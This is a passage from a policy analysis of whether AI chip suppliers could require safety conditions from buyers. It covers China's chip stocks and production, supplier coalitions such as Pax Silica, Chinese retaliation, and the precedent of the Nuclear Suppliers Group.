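If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch expects it to produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. In an optimistic case, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million in 2030. It would still be far behind Nvidia, but a supplier trying to enforce a safety condition should also worry about the absolute number, because a million H100 equivalents would fill 50 clusters of 20,000, each large enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

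#### Doing without EUV

Epoch thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Until then, SMIC has to rely on older machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips.

Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking layers of circuitry, which it calls LogicFolding. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The method already works in a phone chip, but an AI chip is much larger and hotter, and making two working layers is harder than making one. Huawei's roadmap puts the first stacked Ascend chip in 2030, and Epoch expects Nvidia to have stacked chips with much finer transistors two years earlier.

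#### Can other countries buy them?

Other countries can buy very few Chinese AI chips. Xu says Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports because it can't supply all of its Chinese customers, according to Kiến Thức. It may send limited quantities to countries with an urgent need. Exports could grow quickly if Beijing decided that winning foreign customers was worth a shortage at home.

### Adding the sources together

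China's installed chips are the ones it bought legally, smuggled in or made itself, so adding them to those figures would count every chip twice. Megaspeed's chips could also be counted twice. A chip belongs in the rented total if Chinese customers use it in Malaysia, or in the smuggled total if someone has moved it to China, but not in both.

ChinaTalk's count, which mostly covers chips acquired up to the end of 2025, gives:

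| Source | Central estimate, H100 equivalents | 90% range | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Epoch AI: 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | King: probably near 670,000 |
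| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The low and high ends of the total's range are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. That would be right only if the four estimates were all too high or all too low together. If their errors are largely independent, the true range is narrower.

Nearly half of the legal stock is H20s, and counting chips in H100-equivalents understates their usefulness. An H20 counts as only about 0.15 of an H100 because its arithmetic is slow, but its fast memory can make it better than an H100 at running a trained model.

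A second ChinaTalk analysis, which estimated China's capacity from the computing power that its AI services and training runs need, also arrived at 2.8 million H100 equivalents. It found that China needs at least 558,000, then assumed that the country uses 20 per cent of its capacity at any time. Assuming 40 per cent would give 1.4 million, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

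Another check comes from a Chinese government speech, which a reader of the first ChinaTalk article pointed out. The speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to operations on 16-bit numbers, which is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit numbers.

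### What would a cut-off remove?

Suppliers can't take back the roughly 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China. A cut-off could affect only rented chips and future supply, so its effect depends on how much China would otherwise have added.

Suppose that Chinese companies make 1.1 million H100 equivalents a year, which is Huawei's 2026 output plus about a quarter as much again from its Chinese competitors. Smugglers bring in another 400,000, which is between ChinaTalk's and Epoch's figures for 2025. New rentals and legal purchases add 500,000. The last number is the least certain, and assumes that China built up most of its million rented H100 equivalents over about two years. Starting from 2.8 million, and ignoring chips that wear out, the results are:

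| What suppliers stop | China's compute after one year | Loss | After three years | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 million | | 8.8 million | |
| New sales and new rentals | 4.3 million | 10% | 7.3 million | 17% |
| All sales and rentals | 3.3 million | 31% | 6.3 million | 28% |
| All sales, rentals and smuggling | 2.9 million | 40% | 5.1 million | 42% |

If the rented stock is 600,000, the loss in the third row becomes 25 per cent after both one year and three. If it is 1.8 million, the loss becomes 41 per cent after one year and 34 per cent after three. In the earlier bargaining example, the buyer accepted a burdensome condition because it could not replace 60 per cent of its chips. China would lose a much smaller share, even if the suppliers stopped every smuggler.

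The loss is larger when measured against what China could have in an open market. If suppliers sold China 2.3 million H100 equivalents a year, a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would have 14.2 million after three years. The same ban on sales and rentals would leave it with 6.3 million, or 56 per cent less. Suppliers could therefore get more from China by offering to relax the present controls than by threatening to tighten them.

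American policy already includes a small offer of this kind. King reports that licences for the H200 cap each Chinese customer at 75,000 chips. Ten customers buying their full allowance would add 750,000 H100 equivalents, nearly as much as Huawei's whole output for 2026. The chips come with security conditions, and the United States could in principle add safety conditions. But the offer only works if China wants the chips, and Beijing restricted imports of the H20 in 2025 after Washington allowed its sale again.

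### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

If each refusal to sell makes China build its own chips faster, a safety condition enforced by those refusals would gradually lose its leverage. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, observes that Chinese companies seemed to roll out their own chips faster as American controls tightened. After the United States banned the H20, Chinese officials began pressing companies to use domestic chips. Xu argues that these chips may be slower but their supply is guaranteed, which is a strong selling point for customers Washington has cut off before.

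Controls also send Huawei the customers it needs to improve its software. Nvidia found many of CUDA's weaknesses by working with demanding AI companies. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips now help Huawei find the weaknesses in its own software, and DeepSeek has released tools that make Ascend chips easier for others to use, according to ServerNews.

The opposing argument is that China would have built its chip industry even without American controls. If the controls were driving the effort, relaxing them should slow it. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that the decision to sell H200s does not appear to have changed China's push for its own chips. It concludes that the sales help Chinese developers in the short term without keeping them dependent on American designs.

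This is good evidence about the present but weaker about the past. The controls of 2022 and 2023 may have convinced Beijing that it could never rely on American supply. If so, relaxing them later would be too late to change its mind. China's plans for an independent chip industry predate the controls, and researchers cannot observe what it would have done without them.

Defenders of the controls also point out that Chinese production is still far too small. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. A journalist who visited several leading Chinese AI companies came away convinced that a shortage of compute was holding them back. The journalist's article in Understanding AI, *A big lesson of my China visit*, cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as China's entire AI industry.

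Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of control as one. Banning sales of finished AI chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while banning sales of memory and chipmaking machines makes Chinese chips harder to produce. Huawei can currently sell everything it makes, so extra demand adds little to its output, but the lack of memory and EUV machines clearly limits how much it can make. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made Huawei's progress slower, harder and more expensive.

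By around 2030, Huawei and its suppliers may have earned enough from captive customers to pay for the factories they now lack. CXMT alone made a profit of ¥132 billion ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports, and is building two more factories, though that profit came from a worldwide boom in ordinary memory and had little to do with AI chip controls. Foreign suppliers that want to use their leverage to get a safety agreement with China probably have until about the end of the decade before that leverage weakens considerably.

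### Better software and free models

Denying someone chips achieves less if they can get more out of the chips they have. Epoch cites a test in which two programs ran a model on the same rack of Nvidia chips at the same speed for each user. One produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip, and the other produced 9,228. A company that switched from the first to the second would gain almost as much capacity as by buying four more racks for each one it owned.

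Training methods are also improving. If they halve the computing power needed for a given model every year, a developer that lost 30 per cent of its compute to a cut-off could still train the same model about six months later than planned, since log₂(1 ÷ 0.7) is about 0.5.

Better methods also help developers who have plenty of chips. If everyone becomes twice as efficient, a company with seven times as much compute as its competitor keeps its advantage. Efficiency gains therefore weaken a condition meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach more than they weaken a threat to make a country fall behind.

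Chinese AI in 2026 suggests that even a large shortage of chips delays AI development only modestly. China has about an eighth of the world's compute by ChinaTalk's count, yet ChinaTalk's separate estimate, described earlier, is that Chinese developers are only six or seven months behind American ones, partly because they can learn from American models.

Freely downloadable models also weaken the threat, because their users don't have to train anything. Hugging Face reports growing use of models that need less computing power, and more models adapted to Chinese chips. A government that lost access to new Nvidia chips could download one of these models and run it on a few dozen chips it already owned. It would struggle to serve millions of people, but it would have the model's abilities, including any dangerous ones. A safety condition on that government's own developers would not affect a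 model that someone else had trained and published.

### Brazil and Malaysia

An ordinary importer has far fewer ways to replace the chips. The order for 50,000 H100s discussed earlier is about the limit that the Diffusion Rule set for a middle-tier country. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that weaker chips such as the H20 would not have counted towards that limit. A complete cut-off would make those weaker chips unavailable too.

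Smuggling is unlikely to supply the 50,000 H100s. The order is more than a tenth of all the chips that Epoch thinks smugglers took into China in two years, and smuggled chips would be easy to notice in a national data centre. Neither Brazil nor Malaysia makes AI chips. To match the order with Huawei's chips, either country would need about 100,000 Ascend 950s. A government could afford them, at around $2 billion at Epoch's assumed price, but they would use almost 7 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026 while its Chinese customers are still waiting for chips.

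Suppose the country already has 10,000 H100s, wants to import another 50,000 in equal instalments over three years, and could replace a tenth of those imports if it were cut off. After one year, a cut-off would leave it with about 11,700 chips instead of 26,700, a loss of 56 per cent. After three years, it would have 15,000 instead of 60,000, a loss of 75 per cent. The comparable losses for China were 31 per cent after one year and 28 per cent after three.

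Renting is the best substitute. The November rule does not stop a Brazilian bank from renting chips in the United States. To close this route, the suppliers would have to put the same safety condition in cloud contracts. Companies elsewhere in Asia can also pay Chinese data centres to run models for them. In *"Experts" wrong again*, a newsletter post that argues strongly for China's side, kdwalmsley (2026) describes this as a booming export business and notes that a signal takes only about 33 milliseconds to travel from southern China to Singapore and back. Neither option gives a country its own data centre, but both would let its companies keep using AI.

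Malaysia is a less typical importer than Brazil because so many of its chips serve foreigners. McGuire ranks it fourth among the world's importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to its economy, with Singapore third and Thailand fifth. Much of the region's capacity serves Chinese tenants, and Brazil is also building large data centres for ByteDance and others. If the suppliers cut off Malaysia, its government would lose investment, rent and jobs, while ByteDance could look for chips elsewhere. The threat of a cutoff might persuade Malaysia to accept a safety condition, but the developers whose training runs the condition was meant to cover could leave.

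## Would the supplying countries and firms hold together?

Cutting off a buyer achieves little if another supplier takes the order, so unity matters most among suppliers that do the same job. An AI chip needs ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and high-bandwidth memory, so one refusal may be enough to stop a sale. But SK hynix, Samsung and Micron sell much the same memory, and if two of them turn a buyer away, the third can accept a larger order. Governments would have to coordinate most closely on memory, where South Korean and American companies compete, and on ordinary chipmaking machines, where American and Japanese companies compete.

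A memory maker has more to gain from ignoring a safety condition when it has spare capacity. Suppose a buyer that rejects the condition offers $2 billion extra for an order worth $10 billion at normal prices. A company with idle factories and a normal profit margin of 60 per cent would gain $8 billion by accepting. A company that had already sold all its output would have to take the memory from other customers, so it would gain only the extra $2 billion. Samsung has effectively sold out for 2027, so a fairly modest penalty might deter it for now. In a glut, the penalty would have to be about four times as large.

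### What each supplier would gain and lose

A supplier's business in China is a rough measure of how much it could lose if China rejected the conditions or retaliated. The supplier faces this risk even if the conditions apply to every importer.

| Country and companies | Business in China | Possible gain from common conditions | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Nvidia | 13% of revenue in the year to January 2025; very little now | Foreign competitors could not take the orders it refuses | Sales to buyers who reject the terms |
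| Taiwan: TSMC | About 11% of revenue in 2024 | Closer ties with the United States, its main arms supplier | Orders from Chinese phone companies |
| Netherlands: ASML | 23% of equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026 | A say in rules that Washington might otherwise impose alone | Sales and servicing of older machines |
| Japan: Tokyo Electron | About 40% of revenue in the year to March 2025 | The same | Equipment sales, and rare earths for other industries |
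| South Korea: Samsung, SK hynix | Large memory factories as well as sales | Steadier American permission to equip those factories | Chinese action against the factories |

Nvidia has the least left to lose in China. By November 2026 it had stopped shipping even the H200s that the United States had licensed, because Beijing was restricting imports, according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). Nvidia would worry more about a safety condition that drove away customers elsewhere. ASML and Tokyo Electron, by contrast, sell a great deal to Chinese factories but almost nothing to the countries that only import finished chips, so a condition on Brazil would cost them nothing unless China objected to it.

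Both the United States and China can put pressure on South Korea's chipmakers. SK hynix makes roughly 40 per cent of its DRAM in the Chinese city of Wuxi, and Samsung makes a similar share of its flash memory in Xi'an, so China can obstruct these factories at any time. Both factories also use American tools. At the end of 2025 the United States replaced the standing permission to supply those tools with yearly approvals, which lets it put pressure on the two companies every year.

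China tested the memory makers' unity in May 2023, when it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying Micron's chips. American officials had reportedly asked South Korea to discourage Samsung and SK hynix from taking Micron's customers, but the South Korean government left the decision to the companies. If China punished one supplier for enforcing a safety condition, the others could take its sales without formally breaking the agreement.

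### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the equipment controls

The best example of suppliers acting together is the tightening of equipment controls in 2023. After October 2022, American companies could no longer sell many of their machines to advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still could. Officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023 but published no text. Japan and the Netherlands then wrote their own rules, which took effect on 23 July and 1 September respectively. Neither rule named China as its target.

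The Dutch and Japanese rules came more than nine months after the American controls of October 2022. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes the American controls as coordinated with both countries, which makes the process sound smoother than it was. Meanwhile, China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was filling old orders, but Chinese factories also had reason to stock up before the allies' rules took effect.

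The allied rules left several gaps:

- The Dutch rule did not cover some older DUV machines that can still help make advanced chips. The United States brought them under its own rules in October 2023, and the Netherlands took over the licensing in September 2024.
- American rules also covered unlisted equipment if the exporter knew it was going to an advanced Chinese factory. The Dutch and Japanese rules relied mainly on lists of machines.
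- The United States stopped its citizens from supporting advanced Chinese factories, but the allies placed no comparable ban on their own engineers.

Three years later, the governments were still arguing about the remaining sales and servicing. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) describes an American bill, the MATCH Act, that would restrict ASML's sales and servicing of DUV machines in China. The Dutch government sees the bill as an attack on its right to make its own decisions.

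The United States has also rewarded allies for cooperating. When it extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. In a coalition for AI safety, the United States could likewise waive its licence requirements for sales from countries that enforced the common conditions themselves.

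Safety conditions would be harder to agree on than the 2023 equipment controls in one respect. In 2023 the governments had to agree on a list of machines and one unnamed buyer. For a safety condition, they would have to agree on which tests to require, who should judge them and what counts as a failure, and then revise those decisions as models improve. But suppliers might lose far fewer sales, because a buyer that meets a safety condition can still receive its chips, while the equipment controls block sales by design.

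### Could the smaller suppliers act without Washington?

Taiwan can block a particular shipment, and South Korea could try to do the same with memory chips, but either would struggle to keep a safety condition in force if the United States opposed it. Washington wants other countries to adopt American AI technology, and a Taiwanese condition could delay Nvidia's sales. The United States could respond with tariffs or by slowing arms deliveries. It might still tolerate a minor condition, such as asking a buyer to publish the results of its safety tests.

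In 2019, Japan acted alone against South Korea, another supplier. During a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, it began requiring individual licences to export three chemicals that South Korean companies needed for chips and displays. South Korea's factories kept running, and its government paid for domestic production and looked for other suppliers. Japanese companies lost sales, and Japan lifted the measures in 2023. Japan's aims were very different from setting safety conditions, but the episode shows that a customer may start replacing a supplier even if the supplier never cuts it off completely.

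Imposing terms on American companies would be much harder. The Netherlands failed the tests of leverage that Dylan drew from its dispute with Washington. If it joined Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, the group would pass at least one of them, because the United States could not replace all four. But the United States could retaliate against all four, and three of them rely on it for defence. A threat to cut off American customers would also be hard to believe, because carrying it out would immediately hurt the suppliers. North American customers bring in roughly three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, which would be about $30 billion of the $40.2 billion it earned in the second quarter of 2026.

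Smaller suppliers are more likely to shape an American proposal than to force one on Washington. They can delay, ask for exemptions or refuse to enforce the details. When the Netherlands joined the American-led initiative Pax Silica in June 2026, its trade minister lobbied against the MATCH Act during the same visit. According to IO+, joining gave the Dutch another place to negotiate but did not settle the dispute.

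### From Pax Silica to the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a supplier coalition for AI. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to strengthen AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that eight countries attended the first summit in Washington. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration with the United States, while the Netherlands and the UAE did not.

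The group grew quickly. The National's list from June 2026 has 20 countries, including Germany, India, Qatar, the Netherlands and the UAE, plus the European Union. Members contribute very different things. According to the Atlantic Council, Japan and South Korea offer chip manufacturing, Australia minerals, and the Gulf states energy and money to invest. Taiwan takes part as a partner but has not signed.

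On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. No EU country signed. The signatories include the governments that oversee Nvidia and all three makers of high-bandwidth memory, but not those that oversee ASML and TSMC.

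### What did the signatories agree to?

The text, as reproduced by Tulsa Today, does not require signatories to adopt AI safety standards or impose them on chip buyers. It uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The signatories agree that they should pursue two security aims, in the sense used earlier: protecting technologies whose theft or illicit transfer would help hostile actors, and protecting the ports, networks and power supplies on which AI depends.

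The text comes closest to safety when it mentions technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could threaten the signatories' economic or national security. A government could argue that using a model to engineer a pathogen is misuse. But the signatories did not agree to look for dangerous abilities in models, and an accident during careless development would not easily count as misuse.

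They did not agree on common export rules either. They reaffirmed the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", which leaves each country to write its own. They also plan to create working groups, and the State Department has proposed five:

- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation across the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and centres for supply chain security
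- AI security and resilience

The text allows the group on security and resilience to recommend model tests, but American officials have described the coalition's purpose differently. At a Pax Silica event in June, where 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI's opportunities, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction." Helberg leads the initiative, so his view is probably a better guide to its direction than a vague reference to misuse.

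Despite his statement, Washington still imposes some restrictions. That same month, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to its newest models, The National reports. Helberg said he saw AI's dangers mainly as threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity. Washington might therefore consider a proposal to test models for hacking ability, especially if its supporters presented it as a way to protect power grids. But a proposal to slow frontier training would contradict almost everything the coalition has said about itself.

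The United States has been more willing to discuss tests of AI models with China than with chip suppliers. The tests were on Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's agenda for the November talks in China, but the US agreement with chip suppliers does not mention them.

The Atlantic Council argues that Pax Silica needs standards, mainly so that American AI products meet the rules of the countries buying them. This commercial argument might persuade an administration that dislikes regulation. A company selling to ten countries would rather pass one safety test than ten different ones. Common tests of AI products would be a weaker measure than a condition on chip sales, but they would give suppliers a specific standard to require later.

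Signing the Declaration did not guarantee easier access to chips. The day after Singapore signed, the United States announced licence requirements for advanced AI chips going there. Singapore's government began talks with American officials to keep supplies open for legitimate companies, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. The United States had security reasons, but other governments may conclude that joining a supplier coalition does not protect them from unilateral American rules.

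### Would anyone believe American commitments?

A safety condition works only if buyers believe they will lose chips if they refuse it and receive them if they comply. Allies also need assurance that Washington will not restrict their companies and then let American companies make the sales.

American policy has changed often enough to make all three doubtful. The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there in return for a payment to the US government. A Dutch official might reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales of older machines to slow China's production of AI chips while Nvidia sells China finished ones. American officials can reply that machines would help China become independent,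 while a limited number of chips would not. The argument is serious, but it requires allies to trust that the limits will last.

#### The dispute between Treasury and Commerce

The November 2026 rule exposed a disagreement about how leverage works. According to Newsroom America's *Newsweek Reports Rift in Trump Administration Over Nvidia Chip Sales to China* (2026), Bessent wants to withhold advanced technology from China, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thinks selling it could make China dependent on American suppliers. Miller notes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that some analysts made a similar case for letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

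Lutnick's theory has some merit. A supplier cannot threaten to stop sales it has already stopped, and rented chips are especially easy to take away. But the theory works only if the buyer becomes dependent. Beijing has restricted imports of American chips, so the theory works poorly for finished chips sold to China. It fits a country such as Brazil much better, because Brazil has no chip industry to protect.

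The Treasury and Commerce departments also disagreed over a specific case, that of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Bessent said publicly that Treasury and three other parts of the government had wanted for months to blacklist the company, but that "Commerce has the pen". *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* (Hindustan Times) relays an Axios report that President Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November, and that Commerce resisted. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed.

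If Axios is right, even a presidential decision may not lead to a refusal to sell. The buyer in the earlier bargaining example would give in only if it thought the threat was more than 83 per cent likely to be real. A government whose export agency takes six months to act on an order would struggle to convince the buyer of that.

Trump softened the message within hours of the November rule's announcement, saying he understood both sides and would make a decision, according to Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026), in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*. The rule still took effect three days later, which is some evidence that written regulations survive casual remarks. But this president or a later one can withdraw a regulation without Congress's approval.

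#### Blackwell sales in two or three years

During the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in "two years or three years", once the company had something better, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. This fits the administration's handling of the H200, which it released for sale after Nvidia had moved on to a newer generation, so Trump's policy on this point is more consistent than it looks.

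An offer to sell China chips once they are old enough would weaken safety conditions, because China would get the chips no matter how it developed AI. If it refused a condition, it would have to wait two or three years for those chips but would not be permanently excluded. A delay that long could matter a great deal in frontier AI, so a condition might still have some force. The offer would be more useful if the sale also depended on China meeting agreed safety standards.

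Congress could make American restrictions harder to reverse by writing them into law. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China, and Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren have brought it into the final negotiations over the annual defence bill. A statute would strengthen the threat to withhold chips, but it might not strengthen the promise to supply them unless it also set out how a buyer could qualify.

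Nvidia has also moved closer to the government's position. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had long lobbied against strict controls, resigned in November 2026 and returned with Trump's support on 23 November. A week later, the company said it would apply the rule on overseas data centres worldwide and supported writing it into law, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. The announcement came the day before House committees were due to question Huang, so it is weak evidence that Nvidia has changed its view. Still, the company would now find it awkward to lobby openly against the rule.

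### How China has retaliated

China has used its control of minerals to retaliate against chip restrictions since at least 2024. That December it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which analysts widely saw as a response to new American chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short of rare-earth magnets.

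In October 2025 China announced measures that resembled the American rules on foreign-made chips. Some foreign products would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would have reviewed sales for advanced chipmaking case by case. China could then have asked a factory in Taiwan or South Korea to explain what it was making and for whom. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea later that month and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October measures but kept the April licensing requirements.

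China's controls on mineral exports helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). That dispute was mostly about tariffs, and China might not go as far to resist a safety condition, but it showed that American officials will trade away restrictions when shortages threaten American industries.

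#### The Nexperia dispute

China put pressure on a smaller supplier in the autumn of 2025. The Dutch government had taken emergency powers over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, because it feared the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70 per cent of the company's products.

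Nexperia's chips are simple and often cost only a few cents, but cars need hundreds of them. Honda cut production in North America, and European carmakers warned of stoppages. China allowed exports for civilian use to resume in November, after the Trump–Xi truce, and the Dutch government suspended its order. The Netherlands had acted under its own law against a company on its own territory, yet an agreement between the United States and China did much to restart the supply.

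Other companies can make Nexperia's products, which is not true of ASML's EUV machines. The shortage still caused trouble for carmakers because they kept small stocks and needed time to approve replacements. China can therefore do a few months of harm to a country that joins a supplier coalition by cutting off a cheap part, even if other companies can make it. A government may not be able to withstand complaints from its car industry for longer than that.

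#### After the November 2026 rule

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the November rule by accusing the United States of abusing export controls and promising countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

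China's restraint looks more like a tactic than acceptance of the rule, judging by comments from Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis. She told Bloomberg, in an article NDTV republished, that Chinese officials attributed the new curbs to divisions in the US administration and saw Trump as their best hope of avoiding more. She also said that reimposing the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce.

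China also extended its suspension of the mineral ban by only two months, to 27 January 2027, after originally suspending it for a year. The wider truce, which includes tariff relief and the pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls, ends on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund explains in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exports to American military users remain illegal during the suspension and that exporters still need ordinary licences.

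Trump and Xi can talk again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but new disputes are arising quickly. In late November, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. A supplier government considering a safety condition this winter would have to guess whether China's minerals would still be available by February.

China can also treat the supplying countries differently from one another. Its latest suspension of export restrictions benefits the United States, but BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* says it is unclear whether Japan will receive similar relief from rare-earth restrictions. Washington has asked Beijing to increase rare-earth exports to Japan as well, according to Business Today. If China punished Japan for a joint policy but spared the United States, Japan would have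 an obvious reason to withdraw from the policy.

### Who would bear the cost?

The first weeks of the November rule give some idea of how the costs of an American decision spread. Asianet Newsable, citing the Financial Times, reports in *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* that the two companies paused some deliveries to Chinese customers while they applied for licences. The pauses affected some smartphone chips, although an industry insider expected the United States to approve those. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that South Korean packaging companies may also lose business because the rule greatly narrows a fast route for approving chips through independent packagers.

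At least two companies that build Nvidia servers stopped shipments to Southeast Asia. One did so on legal advice even though an executive considered the servers lawful, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia’s Supply Chain Turmoil Worsens* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report. An executive at one supplier feared being left with expensive boards that nobody could buy. This caution also undermines the promise to supply compliant buyers, because a customer could follow every rule and still not receive its order.

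Investors expected Southeast Asia to suffer, and two Malaysian companies that work on data centres, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each lost nearly a fifth of their market value the day after the announcement. Much of the immediate burden fell on Asian manufacturers and data-centre operators, while an exemption spared American companies in the five newly licensed countries.

A safety condition could be less disruptive. If it covered only the largest training runs and gave buyers a year to prepare, most orders could continue as before. Servers would pile up in warehouses only if many buyers refused the condition or nobody understood the rules. Retaliation is harder to contain, because China can choose targets outside the chip industry. Carmakers suffered much of the harm in 2025, although they had no say over chip controls or Nexperia.

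Suppliers could strengthen a coalition by sharing these losses. They could pool stocks of gallium and rare earths, lend money to companies that China cuts off, and agree not to take customers from a member that China punishes. The San Francisco Declaration mentions coordinated efforts against economic coercion, but its signatories promised no money, minerals or orders to a member under pressure. For now, a Dutch or South Korean government that enforced a safety condition would have to assume that its own companies would bear the losses from any Chinese retaliation.

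## Has a suppliers' club imposed conditions before?

Suppliers of nuclear technology have imposed a condition similar to those proposed for chips. In April 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a club of exporting countries, agreed to sell reactors and nuclear fuel to countries without nuclear weapons only if those countries let international inspectors check all their nuclear material. The condition applies even to parts of the buyer's nuclear programme that the supplier had nothing to do with. CoCom, the Western export-control group of the Cold War, kept technology away from the Soviet bloc but set no conditions for buyers, so its controls were more like today's American chip controls than a safety condition.

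### From one reactor to a whole programme

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common terms of sale. Under their 1978 guidelines, a buyer had to promise not to make explosives with its purchases, let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect them, and pass on the same terms if it resold them.

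These inspections covered only the imports and the material made with them. A country could buy one reactor, learn from running it, and build a second that nobody inspected. "Full-scope" safeguards close this gap by covering all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) records the members' decision to require them. It allows exceptions for sales essential to the safe operation of an existing plant and exempts contracts already signed.

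Chip suppliers would face the same gap. If a condition covered only the chips they sold, a developer could test its models carefully on Nvidia hardware and train a dangerous one on Huawei's. To follow the nuclear example, suppliers would have to require safety rules for every large training run in the buyer's country, whatever chips it used.

The nuclear suppliers agreed on a common rule 16 years after the first country adopted its own. Canada began requiring full-scope safeguards in 1976 and the United States in 1978, but Japan waited until 1989 and Germany until 1990, according to Strulak's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993). The UK, France, Belgium and Switzerland also adopted the condition, according to a summary of a British Foreign Office paper, *Page 4 from FCO 177-96* (2023). After 1977 the group did not meet for more than 13 years. Strulak, the Polish diplomat who chaired the 1992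 meeting, blames this mainly on some suppliers' commercial interests. He attributes the group's revival to the end of the Cold War and to the 1991 Gulf War, which revealed how much Iraq's secret weapons programme had gained from members' exports.

The United States had already used its market position to press the others. Krause's *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) describes a 1978 American law that worked much like the foreign direct product rule for chips. The law made it almost impossible for anyone using American nuclear technology, licences or fuel to export plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. West Germany kept its 1975 agreement to sell such technology to Brazil but never again encouraged similar exports outside the Western world.

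### Did buyers change their behaviour?

Some buyers accepted inspections when they wanted reactors. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires full-scope safeguards, in 1975, while Canada was making ratification a condition of selling it a reactor. Egypt signed the treaty in 1968 but ratified it only in 1981, when it was seeking Western reactors. Both countries ratified under conditions that individual suppliers had set, before the common rule existed.

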